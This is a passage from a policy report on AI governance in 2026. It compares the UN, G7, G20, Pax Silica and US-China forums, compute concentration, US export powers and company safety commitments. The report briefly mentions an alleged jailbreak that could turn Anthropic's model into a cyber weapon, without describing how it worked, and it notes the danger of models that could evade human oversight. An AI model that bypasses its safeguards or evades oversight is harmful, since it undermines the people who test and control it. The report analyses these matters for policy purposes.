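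The administration seems to accept some of this. Nextgov quotes a State Department official who opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", and the official preference is to do that with like-minded countries. So the dispute with Spain is mainly over who should coordinate.

Washington also argues that countries become sovereign by owning good American technology, which Kratsios offered in New Delhi. CSIS sees this as a strategy in its own right, because American standards spread without negotiation if enough countries build on American systems. The buyers then depend on American decisions about supply, and the temporary block on Anthropic's models was a warning of this. On 20 November 2026, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*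 (2026). If he means it, selling other governments AI that runs on their own soil will be much harder.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the largest American-led alternative. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration that encourages partnerships along the technology supply chain. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate statement, and more than 12 affiliated countries took part.

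At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. More governments signed the statement than belong to the initiative.

The practical work centres on a planned digital platform that would verify where semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed their shipment. It would connect with the systems that customs offices and ports already use. The department is paying for the work with money repurposed from the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. If the Panama pilot succeeds, other members will join.

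Several of the new partners are also prominent supporters of the UN process. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel and the Dialogue, El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue's first session less than two weeks after the Washington summit, and the EU has defended both bodies. These governments evidently see no need to choose between the UN process and Pax Silica, and they may be right, because the two hardly overlap. Pax Silica helps its members secure chips and minerals, but it offers little help to a government worried about losing control of a powerful model.

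### The G7 and the G20

The G7 leaders' summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June adopted nine declarations. One, on children's online safety, covers AI systems suited to a user's age, such as chatbots that change their language for children, and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also supports moving from separate national regulations towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies, which is in tension with the American view that each government should choose its own rules. The leaders also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They did not mention the G7's reporting framework for AI developers in their texts, although officials had updated it a month earlier.

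The United States had more control over the G20 in 2026 because it held the presidency. It invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September to discuss what it called the Carolina Principles. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). The principles likewise encourage governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI, and also to make rules sector by sector, work closely with companies when vetting new technology, and consider the downsides of delay.

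Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. The principles are not binding, and InfoCom reports that some participants had other priorities. Virkkunen supported innovation but warned of new threats, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, asked the ministers to set up safety tests. The ministers' accompanying statement has six parts, none devoted to safety: pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment.

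The agreement weakens two of the American arguments against the UN. Washington had asked other governments to adopt common principles for domestic regulation, which is a mild form of what it accuses the UN of doing. It also welcomed China's signature. Kratsios told reporters on 1 September that China had signed, though he did not give them a copy of the document, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*.

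The next step is for G20 leaders to adopt the principles in December, when Trump hosts them at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. Ministers from every member already support the principles, so formal adoption seems likely.

### The talks with China

The most consequential of these arrangements would be between the United States and China alone. On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

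Less than a week later, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Its fact sheet did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz said it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

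The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

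Afterwards the Americans described two results. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would matter because the UN bodies are not allowed to discuss military AI. But the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's own words were broader and vaguer. He said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

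The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ called the announcement a new move for him and said it followed a series of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Trump did not explain what the guardrails would require, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

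Days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because he would decide on joint guardrails himself with one other leader, whereas the United States has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

The talks are still fragile. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but that assurance is a weak basis for an alert system that has to work in an emergency, possibly under their successors. They expect to meet again at the G20 in December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so a dispute over chips or minerals could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

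### What the American choices have in common

Washington may seem to prefer small, voluntary groups that it controls. The table below compares the forums by membership and control. None of them produces binding rules on AI.

| Forum | Members | Who set the agenda in 2026 | Could the US block a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 experts, appointed by a body of 193 states | The General Assembly and the experts | No. It lost the vote on appointments |
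| Global Dialogue | 193 states | Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, after consultations | No. The co-chairs write the summary |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | The US State Department | Yes, in practice |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | France, as host | Yes. Leaders' texts need agreement |
| G20 | The largest economies, including China and Russia | The United States, as host | Yes. Texts need agreement |
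| US-China dialogue | Two states | Both | Yes |

American influence over the agenda is a better guide to which forums Washington joins than size or legal force, although France set the programme at Évian and India set it in New Delhi. The G20 includes most of the world's large economies, and the New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, has 92 signatories. The Panel has no more power to bind a government than the G20 has.

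The pattern best fits a preference for forums where Washington can block a result. In the G7, the G20 and the talks with China, nothing is issued in America's name without its agreement, and in New Delhi it could have withheld its signature, as it did in Paris. The General Assembly, by contrast, can create a body and appoint its members over American objections, and that body then carries the authority of an organisation to which the United States belongs. This preference would also explain why Washington was comfortable in the Assembly in 2024, when it led the resolution itself.

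Another explanation, which the evidence so far cannot rule out, is that the administration simply dislikes the UN. Both explanations suggest similar advice for anyone hoping to bring the United States back. Weakening the Panel's mandate further would probably achieve nothing, because the Panel already has no power over governments or companies. Offering Washington a say in how the UN chooses the experts and frames their questions might work better, but most other members would see that as a privilege, and those that care most about equal treatment would be the first to refuse it.

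## How much depends on where the frontier developers are?

A forum without the United States covers at most a quarter of the computing power in the world's largest known AI supercomputers. This is the strongest figure in support of the view that such a forum can achieve little. But it measures only where the chips are, and a government's hold on a company also depends on where its headquarters, staff and customers are. The figure also overstates what American membership would add, because the US government has no clear power to make a company test a model before releasing it, even though in June 2026 it cut off all foreigners from an American company's newest models.

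### Four meanings of location

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is in California, so whether it counts as British or American depends on what one wants a government to be able to do.

The location of a developer's headquarters matters most when a government wants to give orders to its managers. The British government can regulate Google DeepMind, which operates in London, but the American government can put pressure on its parent company, Alphabet. A British promise about Google DeepMind's models would be hard to keep if the American government told Alphabet to do something else.

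The chips may be in a third country. The government there can inspect a data centre or cut off its power, but this control is limited. McNeil (2026) points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that a country can build data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

Staff know how to build models, and employing foreign staff can also make a company subject to export law. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Governments with no developers can still have some influence if developers have customers in their territory. The EU, for example, sets conditions for models sold in its market.

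In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from accessing two Anthropic models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. If it applied the same order to Google DeepMind, British researchers in London would lose access to a model they had helped build, and the British government would have no say.

### Measuring concentration

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, public and private, in 2025, and China had 15%. All other countries together had 10%. A forum's coverage is the sum of its members' shares, so a forum of every country except the United States would cover 25%.

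The Panel also reports that American institutions released 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, a total of 107. The same calculation with these figures gives a rather different answer.

| Who belongs to the forum | Coverage by computing power | Coverage by notable models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China only | 90% | 88% |
| Every country except China | 85% | 67% |
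| Every country except the United States | 25% | 45% |
| Every country except those two | 10% | 12% |

The countries that signed the Paris statement, which included China but not the United States, together account for between 15% and 25% of computing. Those that signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which included the United States but not China, account for between 75% and 85%, as do the members of the International Network. The share is at least 90% for both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. These figures are rough because they apply one year's shares to four different years.

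Computing power is probably the best single measure, but it is easy to misread. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) reports that the United States "controls" about three-quarters of the power, whereas the Panel wrote only that the computers are located there. A data centre that an American company runs abroad counts towards the host country's share, and one that a foreign company rents in Texas counts as American. The list includes only known clusters, so it understates the computing power of any country that hides some of its clusters. It also does not separate chips used to train new models from those used to answer users' questions.

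The governments that host ASML and TSMC have far more influence over frontier AI than their share of its computing power implies, because they could interrupt the supply of chips. According to the United Nations report, a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain. These companies include ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the most advanced chips.

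Counting notable models gives a specialised research model the same weight as a frontier one, so it probably overstates the role of countries that have no frontier developers. The Panel observes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A promise about frontier models made at a forum that includes neither country would therefore probably cover closer to zero than to 12% of them.

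The United States seems even more dominant if only record-setting models are counted. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, in its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models set the top score on the index in March 2023, August 2025 and September 2026. On those dates, a forum without the United States had no jurisdiction over the leading developer.

However, a record doesn't show how close the runner-up is. According to Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models now alternate in first place on the benchmarks. This account is third-hand, and one country can stay ahead on average even when the lead on individual tests changes. Even so, it is evidence against treating the American companies as the only ones that matter.

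### If open models are only months behind

Another measure of concentration is the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is the time an open model takes to match what the best closed model could already do. A developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The length of the lag depends on the test, but a lag of months would considerably change the value of a forum's coverage.

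Suppose the best open models trail the best closed models by six months. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle also kept doubling every four to seven months, as the Panel estimates, the best open model could handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed model could. Governments with jurisdiction over every closed frontier model could then delay the spread of a dangerous capability by half a year, but not prevent it.

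Half a year is still useful because companies and hospitals could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Every government could also use tests of the newest closed models to learn what open models were likely to do next, so American cooperation on testing would be valuable even to countries that mostly use open models.

But promises to restrict a model would need more members. The developer of an open model cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it, and the United Nations report rates such a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". To reach developers before they publish, a forum would have to include every country whose companies publish strong open models, most importantly China. To deal with misuse afterwards, it would also need the countries where people run the copies, which could be almost anywhere. The case for broad membership gets stronger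 as the lag shortens.

Open models can also gain influence without being the most capable. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use produces real-world data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the two Anthropic models became unavailable in June, companies rushed to replace them with rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. The substitutes were evidently good enough for some of the work, though they may not have been as good.

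### What Washington can make developers do

CAISI relies on agreements that developers can leave when they choose. Five of the most important developers take part: Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its staff can evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do.

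Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also makes cooperation voluntary for developers. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump had abruptly postponed signing that draft.

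The order is narrow as well as voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on their cybersecurity capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight would not qualify on those grounds, although ministers singled out these two dangers in Seoul. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not explain what officials should do with their 30 days beyond identifying a covered model, or how the arrangement fits with CAISI's testing. Section 3(c) also rules out reading the order's frontier-model provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release.

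Washington's strongest formal powers are over exports. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. These controls limit what developers in other countries can build, but they give the government little authority over an American company that buys and uses its chips at home.

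### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used one of these letters to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

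The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated one serious enough to turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

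Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the standoff on 30 June by withdrawing the licence requirement, and access returned on 1 July. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. An export control requires an export, but a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model, because its weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its controls, and has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The department also justified a ban on nearly every foreigner with a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China. The company Legion Legaltech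 challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The government also has arguments on its side. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive because officials who fear that foreigners could obtain such capabilities would sensibly stop access first and examine the technical evidence later. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it does not explain why a rule about certain military users should apply to everyone abroad. An order limited to the weights, or to users in named countries, would be much easier to defend.

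The order shut the model down only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. Export law restricts what foreigners receive, so a company able to make that check could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig now advises businesses to identify which users are foreign nationals, in case other models face similar controls. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next such order will leave the model running in the United States, where it could still do harm.

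For the same reason, export law does little about dangers inside a company. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that a government willing to block a model could also prohibit hazardous activities such as fully automating AI development. The government might want to, but a company that automated its research in California with American staff would not be exporting anything.

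### Could the United States keep an international promise?

It could keep some kinds of promise today, and would need Congress for others.

| If Washington promised to... | Could it do so now? | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from a particular country | Yes, through export licences | Little |
| Stop foreigners using a dangerous American model | Probably, and within hours | Clear authority over remote access |
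| Test frontier models before release | Yes, with companies that agree | Power to compel a company that refuses |
| Tell other governments about serious AI incidents | Only those it learns about | A general duty on companies to report |
| Block a release at home or halt a training run | It has no clear power to | A new law setting standards and a procedure |

The government's powers are strongest in the first two rows, which mostly concern keeping American technology from other countries. The promises that foreign governments have asked for at the summits are closer to the last three rows. The United States can now promote outside evaluations, as the Seoul ministers wanted, but if a developer withdrew from its CAISI agreement the day before a launch, officials would have no obvious way to require a test.

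In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to software that customers use online. The bill would strengthen the legal basis for an order like the June one, but it would not create a power to require testing.

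The government also has leverage as a customer. On 5 June Trump ordered agencies to end national security contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. He could in principle make independent testing a condition of such contracts. This would not need a new law, but a company could avoid the requirement by giving up the business. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June order continued that dispute. Foreign governments would struggle to rely on a power that seems to depend on which companies the administration likes.

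Not every developer opposes a legal requirement. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Axios reported in late June that both Anthropic and OpenAI were urging the administration to codify a process for reviewing new models. Companies can also make voluntary commitments, but only a law would bind a rival that prefers not to make them. The larger obstacle is the administration, which expressly disclaimed any power to license models in the executive order.

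Foreign governments also have to consider how long an American promise would last. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced AI models under export control in its final weeks, and Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An executive order is just as easy to reverse. A statute is harder to undo, and so is a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If Washington promised to test models before release, its partners could better judge how long the promise would last by whether Congress had legislated than by the rank of the official who signed.

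## Can companies take part in place of their governments?

Companies can take part in place of their governments only to a limited extent. Most of the American companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety plans did so, even though their government had by then turned against that kind of summit. But the companies decide what goes into these plans and can rewrite them, and four of the largest companies have since weakened their promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

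### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted two of the others, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. China signed none of the governments' texts at Seoul, so Zhipu made a commitment there when its government did not. Four more companies joined later.

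Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for managing severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit in February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies would set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how they would keep the risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. No government promised anything that specific at any of the four summits.

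The companies said their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. They also promised to take advice on thresholds from their "home governments" as appropriate, consider those governments' test results, and share details with them that were too sensitive to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most signatories is the United States. So if a forum turns to American companies because the US government is holding back, the companies' promises still depend partly on that government.

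### Who published a framework

Most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise when it came due, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies. Several caught up later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

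| Headquarters | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a plan for severe risks.

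Nine of the 11 American signatories had published, compared with three of the nine from other countries. So a company can keep this kind of promise without much encouragement from its government. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, yet the leading French developer did not publish in time. However, the difference may not be due to nationality, because the American group includes most of the frontier developers, which face more scrutiny from journalists, customers and regulators than smaller companies do.

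### What the frameworks commit companies to

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but publication is little evidence that the plan is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard.

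Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on the criterion for stating the most risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

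These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to estimate some of the risks from AI. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, and immature science can't explain it there, because methods such as internal audits and a senior executive responsible for risk are old and familiar.

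Companies' scores also varied widely on their plans to keep governments informed. Anthropic and G42 each got 90% for saying what they would share with governments and other companies, while OpenAI got 10% because it did not specify this.

The study's main weakness is that it measures documents instead of conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A cautious company that says little in public could score worse than a careless one with a well-written plan. The researchers also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

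Outside reviewers could check whether companies follow their own plans. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that when commitments are vague, the reviewer's verdict depends heavily on interpretation. It suggests that companies first turn their promises into specific controls, as financial firms do. Anthropic has committed to outside reviews about once a year, but they cover only whether it followed its procedures, so it could pass a review even if those procedures had failed to make a model safe.

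### What happened to the promise to stop

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the latest broad scoring of AI companies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments, but two of those, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework.

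The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact grades, but the evidence of a retreat on pausing doesn't depend on the grades. Stelling and colleagues also note that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

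It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. It had agreed not to deploy a model whose risks it could not control, but the agreement also allowed it to change its approach if it gave reasons, which it did. Both readings are defensible, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, identifies this as a basic defect of voluntary commitments: companies revise them alone and answer to no forum for their safety decisions.

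Competition explains much of the retreat. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals that continue, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But according to the index, they would do so only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. American companies can't arrange that by themselves, because someone would have to inspect Chinese developers and Beijing is unlikely to let an American competitor do it.

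### New Delhi and the Hiroshima reports

The company promises in New Delhi were much easier to keep. On 19 February 2026, companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among them. The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing across languages and cultures. TIME observed that the commitments did not openly refer to the earlier summits' work on AI risks.

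Both promises could be useful. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Hindi, and economists need better data on how people use AI. But neither promise requires a company to delay or withhold anything. The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators include the Seoul commitments but not those from New Delhi.

The G7's Hiroshima process relies on disclosure. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The other three are Chinese. Two of the five US developers in the index were therefore missing, so a government's membership doesn't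 ensure that its companies take part either.

The index credits companies for submitting a report, and the institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell the public. At a July meeting of policy specialists summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier developers reduce risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. The questionnaire, which officials updated in May 2026, now draws on additional sources of data, and officials are encouraging companies to classify incidents using a common OECD scheme. That would make the reports easier to compare, but they would still be self-reported.

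### Executives beside heads of government

In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups to the G7 summit in Évian. They discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, objected to the picture of leaders and technology executives at one table while everyone else looked on. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she preferred the UN Panel's approach because researchers from many countries produce findings that others can challenge.

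The American government also took part at Évian, so the AI for Good Global Commission is a better test of whether companies can stand in for governments. The UN's International Telecommunication Union launched the commission in July. It has about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Singapore and Nigeria, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a seat, although the Chinese company ZTE does.

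The Commission left out civil society groups and academics, some of whom protested in an open letter. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The objection is practical as well as about fairness, because an executive who knows how a model performed in tests may be the last to learn that a welfare office is using it badly.

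The Commission's work also has little to do with frontier safety. Its members aim to expand access, build trust and help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. American executives can join such a project without giving up much, and their presence doesn't suggest that they would agree to limits on their models in that forum.

### What companies can and cannot supply

The argument for inviting companies is that they control the systems and hold the information about them. Without American developers, a forum would have to guess how the leading models behave before release. When the Seoul commitments came out, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted that they would help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. He was right, because researchers could compare the companies only after those companies had published their plans.

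Lawmakers have also built on the promises. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a wider move from voluntary principles to specific requirements. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN Panel, welcomed the Seoul promises in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them. So far the penalties have come from governments with power over the companies, not from the summits.

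A forum that cannot compel companies can do little when one changes its mind. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Biden administration supported this testing, so opposition from the US government does not explain the lack of access.

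Companies also have a stake in the rules. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so each careless release could lower the standard for everyone else. An established developer might also support expensive tests that a smaller rival could not afford. These conflicts of interest are a reason to consult companies but not let them set the thresholds alone.

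A company may be unable to keep its commitments even if it intends to. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic made no distinction between foreign customers and foreign government testers. An American developer can offer a forum early access to its models only as long as the US government allows it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

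All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, and the accord fills some of the gaps in those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found board-level oversight of risk at only three of the 12 companies, and seven scored zero on internal audit. If the six carry out the accord, it could improve their safety practices more than anything they promised in New Delhi.

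Companies may find a voluntary promise to Trump harder to abandon than one made in Seoul, because Washington buys their products and regulates their exports. Other governments had no part in the accord, and none of its reported terms entitles them to see the auditors' findings. The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit could ask the six companies to share those findings with the International Network. They could do this without an American signature, as long as Washington did not object.

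## Do scientific reports and joint testing need US backing?

Scientific reports on AI don't need the US government's endorsement, but testing the newest American models before release depends on its goodwill. The United States stopped endorsing the International AI Safety Report in 2026, and the report came out much as before. That September, the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from Britain's testing institute, and did not drop the request until October.

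"US backing" may mean that American scientists take part, that the US government endorses the work, or that American companies let outsiders examine their models. A body can have one without the others. Uma Kalkar, who works for an organiser of AI safety events, told Axios (2025) that Americans had attended these events, but that sometimes no one from the US government had.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | International Network |
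|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | A chair leads independent writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Each government staffs its own institute |
| American and Chinese involvement | US institutions employ 10 of 33 writers; a Chinese university employs two of 24 senior advisers | Four of 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies | The US is a member and China is not |
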